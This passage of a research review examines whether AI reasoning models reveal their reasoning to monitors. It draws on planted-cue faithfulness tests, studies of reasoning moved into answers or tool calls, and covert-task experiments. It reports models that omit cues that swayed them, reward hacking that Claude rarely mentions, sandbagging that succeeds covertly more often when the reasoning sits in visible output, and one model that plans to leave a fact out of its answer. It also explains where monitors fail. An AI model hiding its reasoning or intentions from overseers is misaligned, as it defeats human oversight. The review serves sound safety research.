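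These notes could still help Claude reason. Customers see only a summary of each note, but Claude receives the full text when their software sends the note back with the next request, so it can use a conclusion from the note in later steps. How much reasoning the notes contain is unknown. They would also give a monitor an incomplete record, since Claude can skip them and, according to Anthropic, writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls.

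### Reasoning with thinking switched off

Customers can't turn thinking off on several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that when Claude decides how much to think, it may skip thinking on some turns, and those turns have no thinking block.

Claude Opus 5 lets customers disable thinking at most effort levels, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes two problems that can result. The model sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never runs. It can also put thinking tags in its visible reply, and telling it not to think makes this more common. Anthropic says these problems happen "occasionally" but gives no rate. The stray tags suggest that the model still tends to think when the setting is off, but they don't prove that it has moved its reasoning into its visible output.

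Researchers have measured this in open-weight models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, studied Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can run with thinking on or off. The software turns thinking off by supplying an empty thinking block. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode. They counted words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often appear when a model reconsiders something. These are the results on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems:

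| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reflection words in all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no thinking mode | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 63.3% | 11,395 | 12,184 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote more than twice as much as the older model and sometimes corrected itself. It corrected itself far less than with thinking on, so at most a fraction of its usual deliberation had moved into the answer.

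Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge whether the visible answers contained reasoning. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three maths and science tests, the judge found reasoning in 92–100% of answers written with thinking off. This is the highest reported rate of reasoning outside the thinking block, but it should be interpreted with caution. The paper's sample prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, so a model that showed its working was following instructions. The judge would also count an ordinary worked solution as reasoning.

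A comparison of two models with the same starting point gives better evidence that thinking spills over into answers. The researchers trained one only on direct answers and the other on a mixture of direct answers and long thinking. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the mixed model averaged 2,971 tokens with thinking off, compared with 430 for the direct-answer model. Its responses contained 64,622 reflection words, compared with none in the direct-answer model's. The effect varied widely between tests, and on AIME 2024 the mixed model used just one reflection word with thinking off. A different training recipe, which included more direct answers and taught the model to think before teaching it to switch modes, cut reflection words on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522 while maintaining accuracy.

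### Training can bring the reasoning back

Qwen3's answers become more like its thinking when developers train it with thinking off. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on maths problems with an empty thinking block, rewarding correct final answers. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%. Its average answer grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and the number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13. With thinking on, the original models used 120 to 130 reflection words.

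The researchers then tested whether the model had learned new ways to solve problems or was using the reasoning it already did in thinking mode. They multiplied the changes that training had made to the model's weights, without training it further. The model began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, even though the software had already closed the block before the answer began. The original model never did this in 1,260 responses with thinking off, but the model with tripled changes did it in 51% of responses. The marker came about 91% of the way through a typical response that contained it, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode, so the model was writing something very like a thinking block inside its answer.

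Zhu and colleagues also found a small set of directions in which the original 8B model's activations differed most between the two modes. When they reset the trained model's activations in those directions to the original model's values, 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, reached a similar result with three small open-weight models and three training methods. They measured the average shift in a model's activations when thinking is turned on, then removed the part of that shift that training had added. In the nine trained versions that had improved and moved toward thinking mode, they estimated that 42–79% of the accuracy gain depended on the shift. Pushing activations by the same amount in a random direction made almost no difference. Adding the shift to untrained models reproduced most of the gain from training.

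These experiments provide better evidence of cause than the examples found in transcripts. The training rewarded correct answers, and writing out more reasoning helped the models get them. When the thinking block was closed, the models could only write that reasoning in the answer, and they did so without being rewarded for hiding anything. However, the results come from small models solving maths problems, and an agent that can think freely has much less reason to put its reasoning elsewhere.

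### The missing rate for deployed agents

No published study has measured how often deployed agents move reasoning out of their thinking blocks. The Qwen3 figures cover written answers, not code comments, shell commands or scratch files, and they were measured with thinking turned off, so they can't be used to estimate what an agent does when it has a thinking block. The reports from programmers come from real use, but people post transcripts that look strange, and nobody knows how many ordinary ones they passed over.

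A developer could begin to measure how often its agents reason in tool calls by sampling those calls and checking each passage of apparent reasoning against the raw thinking that came before it. If the thinking already contained the same steps, the passage would count as a copy. If it didn't, the developer would still have to determine whether the agent was working through the problem or explaining its code, perhaps by rerunning it from the same point with the comments removed to see whether it wrote worse code. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but for Claude and GPT models they would need the companies' help. Asking Opus 5 to write out its reasoning in a reply is not a dependable substitute, because Anthropic warns that it may refuse.

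## Planted-cue experiments: does the model mention what swayed it?

Researchers can find reasoning in an unexpected part of a transcript, but not reasoning that the model never wrote down. To detect an omission, they need to know in advance what influenced the answer. They can add a suggestion to a question, check that the model's answer changes, and then look for any mention of the suggestion in its chain of thought.

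### How the test works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the runs in which the model switched from some other option to the one the cue points to.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the reasoning in those runs and decide whether it mentions the cue.

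Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it mentions the cue and *unfaithful* if it doesn't. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. They found that these features changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

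Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and then answers them again with cues that each point to an option it didn't choose the first time. It switches to the cued option 240 times, and its reasoning mentions the cue in 60 of those runs, so the raw mention rate is 60/240, or 25%. But models also change their answers by chance. If the model switched to each of the two remaining options 40 times, then about 40 of the 240 switches to the cued option were probably chance too. That leaves about 200 switches caused by the cue, and a corrected rate of about 60/200, or 30%.

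This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly across the options. The AI safety group Redwood Research points out in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* that the assumption fails when the cue is correct. A correct cue can only cause a switch on a question the model first got wrong, and a second attempt often fixes the mistake without the cue. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 graduate-level science questions twice with no cue. It got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If 100 of the 240 switches in the example were fixes the model would have made without the cue, the mention rate would be 60/140, or 43%.

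Step 3 also discards most of the data. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many failed to mention the cue in those cases too. These omissions are harder to interpret, since a model that ignored the cue has no influence to report.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), published in April of that year. It tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There were six kinds of cue:

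- an opinion from the user or an expert;
- an earlier turn, written by the researchers, in which the model appears to have chosen the cued option already;
- a black square next to the right option in ten worked examples, and next to the cued option in the real question;
- invented metadata with a field for the answer;
- a piece of grading code that accepts only the cued option;
- a message telling the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system, giving the answer, and leaving it to decide whether to use it.

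Claude mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over all six cues. For the class of prompts that includes the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* groups the potentially harmful cues differently and reports 20% for Claude and 29% for R1.

Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it omitted the cue and 1,439 when it mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving cues out to save space. The Decoder took the extra length as a sign of considerable effort spent on misleading justifications. Question difficulty is another possible explanation. Harder questions may produce longer reasoning, and Anthropic found that models also mentioned cues less often on those questions.

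Anthropic then tried to raise the rates. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct answers, hoping that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also make that reasoning more truthful. Mention rates rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 20% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

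The last experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic planted cues that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded Claude for choosing those answers. Claude learned to choose them on more than 99% of the questions, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned the hack less than 2% of the time. Often it made up an argument for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases cancer risk, the cue points to fish and the model argues at length for that answer.

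This is the most worrying result in the study, because real reward hacks also come from training, but it may also be the easiest to explain. The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing encouraged the model to mention the cue, and after enough practice the model can pick whatever the cue points to without working anything out. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that omissions in general may also come from training that penalises a model for admitting to dubious shortcuts in its answers, which could affect its thinking even if nobody trains the thinking directly.

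### The same model, 39% or 75%

Later work shows that mention rates depend heavily on the model and the test setup. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, and the models switched to the cued option 10,276 times. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young offers three likely reasons for the gap: more explicit cues, possible updates to the hosted model, and broader criteria for what the judge counted as a mention.

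Redwood Research couldn't reproduce the R1 figures either, and found that the choice of judge probably matters a lot. The rate was close to Anthropic's when Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, judged R1's transcripts, but far higher when the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts.

One disagreement between the judges concerned a question about an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. Leaked grading code pointed to seeking a court-appointed guardian. R1's thinking came back to the code repeatedly, argued that it shouldn't rely on it, and ended by favouring the patient's right to refuse. Its answer then chose the guardian, for reasons that left out the code. Opus 4.8 judged this faithful because R1 had mentioned the code and evidently changed its answer because of it. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the thinking had argued against using the code. A monitor reading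 that thinking block would have had plenty to go on under either verdict. (Young also found many cues that models acknowledged in their thinking but left out of their answers.)

How often models mention a cue also depends on the kind of cue. In Young's tests, they mentioned their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time and an expert's opinion 53.9%, but they mentioned leaked grading information 77.7% of the time and unauthorised access 79.4%. Young's version of the unauthorised-access cue explicitly told the model to use the information, which makes a mention more likely, so the 79.4% is weaker evidence that models would disclose cheating.

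According to Anthropic's documentation, several later Claude models had largely stopped using the cues, so the test no longer worked. Redwood Research tested ten Claude models and twenty others and found that all of them still followed cues, though newer Claude models followed wrong cues less often than older ones did. All thirty models were more likely to mention a wrong cue than a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers dropped questions that a model could answer correctly when asked again. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models stood out for following wrong cues often and rarely mentioning them, but the researchers could judge only summaries of their reasoning, as with other closed models.

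### When the cue comes from a tool

An agent gets much of its information about a task from files, emails and web pages that its tools return. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source of a cue affects what the model writes about it.

The model reads a tool's result rather than writing it, so this study is about unmentioned influences, not reasoning that moves into tool calls.

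Gema and colleagues gave 15 open-weight models, from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, questions on which people's values differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added a cue that revealed the user's leaning, placing the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result. The researchers wrote the tool call and its result themselves, and the model continued from there. They also varied whether the cue was a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

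Their measure requires the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference. Suppose 50 out of 100 answers follow the preference, and the reasoning states that decision in 30 of those 50. The stated-decision rate is then 60% (30/50), and the rate of silent tailoring is 20% (20/100).

| Tool result compared with user message | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
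|---|---|---|
| Stated decisions, fall in percentage points | 8 (GLM 5.2) | 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B) |
| Silent tailoring, rise in percentage points | 3 (Gemma 4-E4B) | 21 (Qwen 3.5-27B) |

Both effects appeared in all 15 models. The 77-point gap is less serious than it looks, because OLMo seldom followed the tool cues. Silent tailoring is a better measure of what an overseer would miss, and it rose by 6 to 17 points among the five largest models. In every model, raw material also produced fewer stated decisions than a plain summary did.

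Gema and colleagues propose three possible causes but establish none. Training may have given models different habits for handling tool results. Models may report information from a user differently from information returned by a tool. Or the automated judge may be worse at recognising a stated decision when the wording refers to a tool.

Telling models to attribute their information narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. If the gap were only a reporting convention, this instruction should have narrowed it. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because silent tailoring to the user's message increased, which is no improvement. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

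The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, look for tailoring in the transcripts. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning as well as the answer added 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue came from the user and made no clear difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly from the reasoning in both cases.

These experiments used a single tool call that the model hadn't chosen, and some of the tailoring was harmless, like matching an explanation to the user's expertise. They don't show how models treat commands planted in a web page. But such commands reach an agent through tool results, so it's worth testing whether models mention being swayed by them.

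### Does silence about an easy cue matter?

The main criticism of all these experiments is that the cues are too easy to use. A model can read "the answer is C" and act on it in a single forward pass. The serial-depth argument implies that it doesn't need to write anything about the cue, so its silence is little evidence of whether it could plan sabotage without writing the plan down. Anthropic conceded that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and that a model might have to reveal its reasoning on harder tasks.

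Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the word "unfaithful" because any explanation leaves things out, and one that omits the cue may be incomplete without being false. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the rate reached nearly 90% within 16 samples for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. Extra samples hardly raised the rate when the cue was metadata or black squares.

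This offers little reassurance for monitoring. If a model mentions a cue in 13% of independent samples, there is about an 89% chance that at least one of 16 samples will mention it, but a monitor gets only the one transcript that led to the action.

METR tested the main criticism by making the cues harder. Its researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses rare, and kept only problems that the model failed in all ten attempts. They wrote 131 cues, some of which gave the answer outright while others hid it in a calculation, such as (123 × 456 + 789) − 49,956, which comes to 6,921. For each cue, they measured how often the model could work out the answer with no written reasoning. The three cues they copied from Anthropic's study were trivial by this measure for all three models they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude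 Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B.

METR also used a looser standard, under which the reasoning passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem without using the clue.

This result depends on the looser standard. When METR checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the clue, models were unreliable even on complex clues. They wrote out the arithmetic but did not always identify its source. Similarly, the bookkeeper needs the notebook to do sums but not to confess. However, the clue's arithmetic looked out of place because it had nothing to do with the maths problem, whereas the bookkeeper's sums would look like ordinary bookkeeping.

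METR then tested whether a monitor could tell that a model was using a clue. It gave the monitor, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It also caught 99% of the runs that used trivial clues, even though the models often didn't mention those clues in their reasoning. Expert testers spent 119 hours looking for ways to make the models hide their use of clues. They found many cases where the models didn't mention easy clues, but they didn't overturn the finding on hard ones or produce runs that reliably fooled the monitor.

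A 3.8% false-alarm rate is still high when misbehaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the monitor would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 runs that didn't. The setup was also artificial, because METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. These instructions made some of the reasoning strange, which probably made the clue use easier to catch. The thousands of runs also came from only about 55 hard clues per model.

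Using maths problems probably helped the monitor as well. A correct answer to a hard problem needs a derivation, so an answer without one is suspicious even if the model never mentions a clue. A question about refugee policy has no derivation to check for, and a model can write a respectable case for whichever side the user prefers. This difference may largely explain why METR's monitor did so much better than the one Gema and colleagues used, although the two scores measure different things.

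### Writing it down without having to

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the comparison of easy and hard cues on 11 models from six families. With simple cues, models silently gave the cued answer 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no cue. With cues that required a calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that did follow the cue generally worked through it openly. Dhoot notes that these results can't show whether a model was unable to use a hard cue silently or merely disinclined to.

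A second experiment tried to separate the two by measuring which cues each model could decode without writing. The results varied a good deal. Most models had to write to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Even when models could have followed a cue silently, they mostly wrote about it, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%.

Models write much of the reasoning that monitors read today out of habit, not because they need to. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors. A stronger model may also be able to use a cue without writing out its reasoning, even if another model has to write it out.

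METR expects chains of thought to be least informative about simple behaviour, such as flattering a user, favouring a protected group when screening CVs, or acting slightly differently during a test. The late-fee agent's shortcut is similarly simple. METR suggests making such misbehaviour harder to carry out. A model may be able to lie in a single forward pass, but if investigators question two copies separately, the copies have to coordinate on the same lie, which may take enough reasoning to appear in the chain of thought.

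## Comparing reasoning in the thinking block with reasoning in the answer

A model that mentions a cue in its thinking may still leave it out of its answer, so someone who reads only the answer gets a different account of the same decision. Some researchers study this by checking what the answer in a single run omits from the thinking before it. Others give a model the same problem several times and change where it can write its working. These designs measure different things, because the answer in a single run mostly reports work the model has already done, while an answer written with thinking turned off has to contain the work itself.

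### What answers leave out

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reused the open-weight models, questions and cues from *Lie to Me*. It examined the 10,506 runs in which a model gave the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. A program searched the thinking and the answer separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where words about the cue appear | Runs | Share |
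|---|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

By this measure, a monitor that read only the thinking could find the cue in 9,222 runs, and one that read only the answers could find it in 3,450. Giving the first monitor the answers as well would add 48 runs. If mentions in the two places were unrelated, about 422 runs would mention the cue only in the answer.

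That row is nearly empty, which is decent evidence against displacement, at least here. If the models had been moving their reasoning about the cue from the thinking block into the answer, those cases would appear in that row.

Much of the 55.4% comes from answers that give no reasons at all, rather than from concealment. Young read more than 60 transcripts, and in most of the cases from models with high omission rates, the answer was a single letter. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned its way to option A, noted that the leaked answer key favoured C, decided to go with C, and answered "C". That answer omitted all of the model's reasoning, including the anatomy as well as the answer key. GPT-OSS-120B also often answered with a single letter, and none of its 819 answers mentioned the cue. A fairer test of candour would count only answers that give reasons.

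Some answers that do give reasons are harder to excuse. In a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported option B, but its answer defended the cued option, D, with a mechanism involving dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B planned an omission, writing "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". Its stated reason was to avoid confusion, which could be an innocent attempt at tidiness, but the omission misleads the user either way.

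The thinking-only rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so omission is not inevitable. The rate also depended on the cue. It was 38.7% for a professor's opinion and 62.7% for unauthorised access to the answers, as we'd expect if models had learned to keep embarrassing things out of their answers. But the highest rate, 72.2%, was for the model's own supposed earlier answer, which isn't very embarrassing.

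Some of the measured gap comes from the method. About 6.5% of the runs hit a limit on output length, which can cut off an answer before it mentions the cue. Young estimates that this changes the overall rate by at most about 3 percentage points, but it matters more for Step-3.5-Flash, which hit the limit in 27% of its runs. The keyword search also misses paraphrases, and it can count words such as "source" and "evaluation" that appear in thousands of tokens of thinking without referring to the cue. Some of the 11.8% may also match the cue by chance.

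Answers also leave things out when there is no cue. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) used a language model to sort the steps that seven open-weight models wrote on maths problems, following a classification of thinking from education research. Steps that checked a result or criticised a method made up 18.8% of the thinking but only 5.4% of the answers, while steps that carried out procedures rose from 33.9% to 44.9%. The models had nothing to hide in these problems, so answers seem to leave out most of the checking by default. This is a problem for a monitor, because the checking steps are also where a model is likely to write that something looks wrong.

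### Moving the work somewhere else

None of this tells us whether a model can do its reasoning equally well outside the thinking block. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, tested this by giving models the same problems with different places to write. One of these was a tool much like Anthropic's think tool. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 80 competition maths problems:

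| Where the model could write its working | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, no request for working | 25.0% | 442 |
| In the answer, on request | 36.3% | 906 |
| In a tool call, shorter working | 81.3% | 1,940 |
| In a tool call, longer working | 91.3% | 3,481 |
| In thinking, low effort | 78.8% | 1,599 |
| In thinking, medium effort | 92.5% | 3,403 |
| In thinking, high effort | 97.5% | 5,526 |

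For similar amounts of text, the tool call and the thinking block gave almost the same accuracy, as the serial-depth argument predicts. On coding problems, accuracy rose from 47% without reasoning to 90% with either the tool or high-effort thinking. The gap was larger on 100 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude Opus 4.8 got 24 right without reasoning, 27 with the tool and 33 with thinking.

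The visible answer was the exception, because Sol had room to write thousands of tokens there but wrote fewer than a thousand. Accuracy stayed at 36.3% even when the researchers asked for exhaustive working in almost the same words they had used for the tool. Luo and colleagues observed that these answers were mostly neat, structured solutions that did not resemble a chain of thought. Apparently, a model can be capable of reasoning at length outside its thinking block and still not do so in an answer, even when asked.

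The text in the tool calls looked much more like thinking. The comparison used two open-weight models with readable raw thinking and a word-overlap score that is 1 for identical texts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two separate thinking blocks on the same problem scored 0.61 on average, while a thinking block and a tool call scored 0.54. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 0.59 and 0.47.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on 47 hard maths problems with thinking left on at high effort, while still requiring them to use the tool. OpenAI's token counts showed that Sol did no separate thinking while writing in the tool on 46 of the problems, and none at any point on 38. For GPT-6 Astra, the numbers were 38 and 18. Most of the remaining thinking came just before the final answer, and it ranged from only organising a finished solution to including new checks or derivations.

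This is about as close as a controlled experiment has come to producing displacement in a current model. The model had a thinking block available and did much of the work in a tool call instead, but it did so because the researchers required it. The setup also failed completely on several newer Claude models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or Anthropic's software caused the failure.

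### Hiding is easier in the answer

Luo and colleagues used ordinary test questions, which gave their models no reason to be less than frank. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested models that did have a reason. It compared the reasoning in the thinking of six open-weight and proprietary reasoning models with the reasoning that researchers elicited in their visible output.

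The two kinds of text differed in five recurring ways:

- planning what the response should look like;
- talking to oneself;
- checking work;
- exploring an approach and backing out of it;
- marking out the structure for a reader.

For some models, a classifier needed only one or two of these features to distinguish reasoning in the thinking block from reasoning in the answer with more than 90% accuracy. The differences weren't universal, since classifiers trained on other companies' models worked poorly on Claude. They were larger on harder datasets and when the reasoning materially changed the final answer. This is a problem for using visible reasoning as a stand-in for hidden thinking, because the thinking should matter most on hard problems.

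The researchers then gave models covert tasks and told them about the monitoring. In a sandbagging task, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, succeeded covertly 47% of the time when it reasoned in its output and 8% of the time when it reasoned in its thinking. The gap arose mainly because the models selectively left out explicit statements of their intentions. In a second task, which involved following hints, monitors were also markedly worse at detecting what models were doing from reasoning in the output than from reasoning in the thinking.

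At those rates, a monitor would miss about 80 of 1,000 such sandbagging attempts when the reasoning is in the thinking block, and about 470 when it is in the answer. The monitor reads the model's reasoning in both cases, so giving it access to the answer doesn't fix the problem. The model reasons less frankly in the answer, which could hurt even a full-context monitor.

METR found a similar difference in August 2025 while replicating a Google DeepMind experiment. The models had to answer hard science questions without letting a monitor detect which subject they were reasoning about. METR used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better when it wrote out its reasoning.

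With thinking off, the models reasoned in their answers and sometimes hid the subject, but doing so made them much less accurate. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.82 at detecting them, and the stronger o3 scored 0.94 (guessing would score 0.5). With thinking on, monitors caught the models nearly every time, because the models began their thinking by saying they planned to disguise the subject.

The monitors in this second condition read both the thinking and the answer. The answers may have been just as well disguised as before, but the models gave themselves away by announcing the disguise in their thinking. So the comparison is a good measure of what a monitor loses when the thinking disappears, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the same reasoning between the thinking and the answer.

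Readers can easily misapply a result because papers use "chain of thought" to mean different things. The DeepMind researchers used it for step-by-step reasoning in a visible answer with thinking off. METR points out that papers from OpenAI and Anthropic use it for the thinking as well as the answer. Someone who took DeepMind's result as a measurement of hidden thinking would have been too pessimistic about how much these models revealed in their thinking.

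METR warns against reading too much into the near-perfect catch rate. The models had been explicitly told to scheme, so they had a plan to write down. A model with subtler goals might not spell them out. Other stress tests have found that reasoning models can obscure harmful intent when researchers pressure them to.

### Why the two kinds of text differ

A model writes its answer for a reader. A good worked solution leaves out the false starts, and a customer who asks which option is right may only want the letter. Writing for a reader, rather than sabotage, probably explains a lot of the missing checks in the maths answers. It would also explain why Sol wrote a tidy solution when asked to reason in its answer but something closer to raw thinking in a tool that nobody seemed to be reading.

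Training is another reason models write differently in their thinking and their answers. Anthropic said in 2025 that users might find Claude's visible thinking "more detached and less personal-sounding" than its answers, because the company hadn't applied its usual character training to the thinking. More generally, developers reward and penalise answers far more than thinking. METR attributes the confessions in its experiment to this, because training had given the models little incentive to follow instructions in their reasoning, so an instruction to disguise that reasoning had little effect.

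*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* supports that explanation. It tested whether models could obey constraints on their writing, such as working through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the constraints in 61.9% of its final outputs but in only 2.7% of its chains of thought. A model that can't keep one word out of its thinking will presumably struggle to keep a plan out of it. However, Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and OpenAI has since found that some kinds of training improve this control.

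Length alone could also explain why a model mentions a cue in its thinking but not in its answer. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a 1% chance of mentioning the cue, wherever the sentence appears. A thinking block of 200 sentences would mention the cue 87% of the time, and an answer of five sentences would mention it 5% of the time, even though the model isn't filtering anything. Young found that thinking was about as long in runs that mentioned the cue only there as in runs that mentioned it in both places (medians of 4,276 and 4,832 tokens), so long deliberation doesn't seem to cause the omission. But that comparison doesn't cover the length of the answers, and an answer of just "C" has no room to mention the cue.

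Length can't fully explain the difference, since *The Monitorability Gap* found that models specifically left out their intentions when they knew about the monitor. But length is a good reason to distrust any comparison that counts mentions without matching the amount of text.

### Reasoning that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, the model reasons in the answer or the tool call because a researcher asked it to. The request could easily change what the model writes, because asking a model to show its working implies that someone wants to read it, which is close to an instruction to write for an audience. An agent that starts puzzling over a file format in a script's comments has received no such instruction.

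Some evidence suggests that unrequested reasoning stays closer to ordinary thinking. Models don't always comply when told to skip their thinking. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, reports that some models go straight to the answer, others resume thinking and then write a second marker to close it, and others resume thinking without writing a marker. In the last case, software that relies on markers would treat the thinking as part of the answer.

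Wang and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. With its thinking block empty, Qwen3-8B set out numbered steps like a textbook, broke off with "Wait — this is not correct", and eventually gave the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it got the right answer, 113. The interruption is no use to a reader who wants a clean solution, and it looks like a habit carried over from thinking. (The prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning, but hardly for that.)

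*Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes such leaks to hybrid models using the same parameters for thinking and for direct answers, which makes the two behaviours interfere. Giving each mode some parameters of its own produced shorter direct answers with far less reasoning in them. If this explanation is right, reasoning leaks into an answer because the network failed to switch modes, and it might reveal as much about the model's intentions as reasoning in the thinking block does. The 47% covert success rate would then overstate what a monitor loses when reasoning moves by accident.

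It could also be too optimistic about agents. Sonnet 4 was answering isolated test questions, whereas an agent trained for months on its messages and commands may have learned much more about what not to put in them. To find out, researchers would have to give agents a realistic chance to cheat, turn thinking on in some runs and off in others, and never ask the agents to show their working. They could then count how often the agents openly state what they are doing, and record whether they do so in their thinking, their tool calls or their answers.

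## How much models can solve without writing anything down

A model only has to write its reasoning down if it can't do it silently. The serial-depth argument proves that silent reasoning has a limit, but researchers have to measure how much a particular model can do within that limit. Until the middle of 2026, the best estimates were that leading models could silently do work that takes a person a few minutes. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are several times higher.

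### Measuring silent reasoning in human minutes

A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning first. Researchers often express it as a time horizon. They estimate how long each problem in a set would take a skilled person, then make the model answer immediately. The model succeeds less often on problems that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and use it to find the human solving time at which the model succeeds half the time.

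A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives enough detail to follow the calculation. One of its fits for Astra has a midpoint of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554. If a person needs t minutes for a problem, the curve gives Astra's chance of solving it silently:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554)

When t is 18.7, the fraction in the inner bracket is 1 and the chance of success is one half. Other lengths give these values:

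| Time a person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 67% |
| 18.7 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

Astra's success rate falls slowly as problems get longer, so its horizon of about 19 minutes is not a sharp cutoff. By this fit, Astra working without writing anything down would fail a fifth of the problems that take a person 90 seconds and solve a third of those that take an hour.

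These percentages leave out lucky guesses. Guessing on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, so under the usual correction a raw score of 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%, counts as 50%. The researchers also gave every benchmark equal weight so that those with thousands of questions wouldn't dominate.

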